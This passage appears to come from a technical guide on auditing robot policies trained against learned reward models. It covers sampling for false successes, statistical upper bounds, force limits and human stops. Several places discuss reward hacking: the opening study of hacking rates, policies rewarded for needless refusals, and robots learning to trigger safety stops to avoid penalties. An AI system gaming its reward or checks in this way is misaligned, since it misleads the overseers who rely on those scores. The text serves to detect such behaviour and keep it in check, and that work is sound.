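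The keyword check on images made hacking more common at every size. In a separate test on chart questions, a large model checked the images instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a check helps only if it is reliable. That is plausible, but the two tests used different tasks as well as different checkers, and the model that checked the images in training was also the evaluation judge.

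In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate. The researchers take this as proof that training created new failures, but the measure can count a failure even if the starting model's answer was also bad. If both models refuse needlessly and the trained one does so in fewer words, the learned reward may rise, and an old failure then counts as newly rewarded. The fall in average quality is better evidence, because it comes from comparing both answers directly.

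The worse rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the scores were noisy, two equally good models would each look worse than the other on up to half of the questions, so a rate of 26.4% alongside an average gain need not mean much harm. The judge's instructions also identified which answer came from the trained model. Inspectors in a robot audit should not know which policy they are watching.

A robotics team can compare the old and new policies more cleanly by running both from the same starting positions and sorting the pairs of runs by true outcome. Positions where the old policy succeeded and the new one failed are the clearest sign of harm, though some will occur by chance.

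### Choosing which attempts to inspect

The audit needs fresh attempts by the policy the team intends to use, because recorded attempts that were suitable for testing the reward model can't contain behaviour the policy learned later. If a person helped the robot during an attempt, the team should count it separately, since it doesn't show that the policy can succeed alone.

False successes are by definition among the attempts that the success test accepted, so inspectors should spend most of their time there and look especially at the highest scores. This makes the raw error rate misleading, and the team has to correct for it. Suppose the test accepts 600 attempts, and inspectors check 30 of the 100 with the highest scores and 30 of the other 500. They find 6 false successes in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw rate is 7 in 60, or 11.7%, but the estimate for all 600 is

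(100 × 6/30 + 500 × 1/30) / 600 = 6.1%.

It also helps to recheck starting positions where the previous checkpoint failed and the new one passes, because training has just reinforced these changes. Mahmoud and colleagues did the same with newly accepted criteria. Checking a smaller random sample of rejected attempts will show whether the test is missing real successes.

The inspectors must not rely on the success test used in training. Liang and colleagues' training recipe for Robometer ends an attempt when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On Luo and colleagues' drawer task, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes, so an audit using it would have rated the wrong behaviour higher.

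The team has to repeat the audit after further training. Wan and colleagues explain that an error margin measured on one set of attempts applies only if later attempts come from the same source, and training changes it. *Physical AI* likewise treats newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release. If the team uses the audited attempts to correct the reward model, it needs new attempts for the next audit.

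### What a clean audit proves

Suppose inspectors check 60 randomly chosen attempts that the success test accepted, and all 60 are real successes. If the true share of false successes were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest p that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

This is the 95% upper bound on the share of false successes. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 5% for n = 60.

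| Attempts inspected | False successes found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The team needs to fix the number of attempts in advance. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to improve robot policies automatically and required 50 consecutive successes at inserting a pin. In a single planned test, 50 successes out of 50 would put the failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But a policy that fails 5% of the time will eventually succeed 50 times in a row if testing continues, after about 240 attempts on average. *ENPIRE* also counts an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task within eight retries, so the result is weaker evidence of how often the first try succeeds.

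The bound assumes that the inspectors are always right. If they recognise only 80% of false successes, finding none in 60 attempts gives a bound of 6.1% instead of 4.9%. The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and drawn at random. Sixty attempts from the same starting position may only repeat one lucky case. A fixed set of positions that works well for comparing checkpoints may not represent normal use.

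Such an audit can easily miss rare harm. If a robot hits a person's hand in 1 of 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no such accident is 94% in 60 attempts and 74% in 299. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% would take 2,995 attempts without an accident. That bound would cover only the tested conditions, so moving the camera, changing the gripper or adding a glass to the table would require new evidence.

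### Limits that do not depend on the score

Checking only the finished tower doesn't show whether the arm hit the table while building it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots in simulation complete a task but break a safety limit along the way. It added safety checks to two existing sets of robot tasks without changing the tasks. The limits included 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for certain objects in transport.

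On table-top tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18–28% of their attempts broke at least one limit. On kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke one. Some of these violations may come from the task itself, since in one kitchen task every successful attempt by every policy broke a limit. The rates depend on where the researchers set the limits, and simulated contact forces can be inaccurate. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

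An audit should report success and safety separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports safe and unsafe successes, safe and unsafe failures, and, as a separate category, attempts in which the robot never touched a relevant object, because a robot that does nothing looks safe. If 100 attempts contain 70 safe successes, 20 unsafe successes and 10 in which the robot never moved, the success rate is 90% but the safe-success rate is 70%.

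Recording should continue after the robot reaches the goal, because an audit that ends at the first success would miss a tower that falls a second later. *SafeStage* (2026) includes 30 tasks about hazards in the final state and checks whether the scene stays safe after the robot first meets the goal.

During training, a stop triggered by falling progress could fail when it is most needed, because the score may rise while the hand crushes an object behind it. In *CaPtain* (2026), the robot stops all motion when the estimated force exceeds 60 newtons, whatever it is doing. A more sensitive guard, with a threshold of 1 newton, normally stops the arm at contact. The median peak force in 85 of these stops was 5.9 newtons, so a team should set its threshold well below the force that would cause damage.

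The right force limit depends on the tool and task. *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026) counts a chiselling attempt as a failure if the force reaches 40 newtons, even when the robot finishes the cut. *PAC-ACT* (2026) uses a threshold of 60 newtons for a metal-contact task. One policy trained by imitation had a median peak force of 105.4 newtons, and further training with a force-safety reward reduced it to 20.7. The median doesn't show how high the force rose in the worst attempts, so the robot still needs a hard stop.

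Xiao and colleagues also keep their limits separate from the reward. If the robot leaves a permitted range of positions and movements, a safety stop ends the attempt as a failure and the robot resets. The coding agents can change the policy and its training code, but not these limits or the success test. A team that copies this design should check whether the reward encourages the robot to trigger the stop. If the reward is negative at every step, the robot may learn to do so to avoid further losses. The penalty for stopping should be at least as large as the losses avoided, and the audit should count how often the stop is triggered.

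A person can catch hazards that the sensors miss. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), an operator judges success because blocked views make automatic classifiers unreliable. The operator can also end an attempt and mark it as a failure if the robot enters a dangerous state. *PAKT* (2026) trains with a learned success classifier, but the operator can hold a button to pause the policy and guide the arm. *PAKT* notes that switching to manual control doesn't guarantee a limit on force.

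People also react too slowly to prevent some accidents. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, contact forces typically stayed above the limit for at most 200 milliseconds at a time, whereas a tilted or displaced object usually stayed that way for longer. An operator may therefore have time to stop a spill, but contact force has to be limited automatically.
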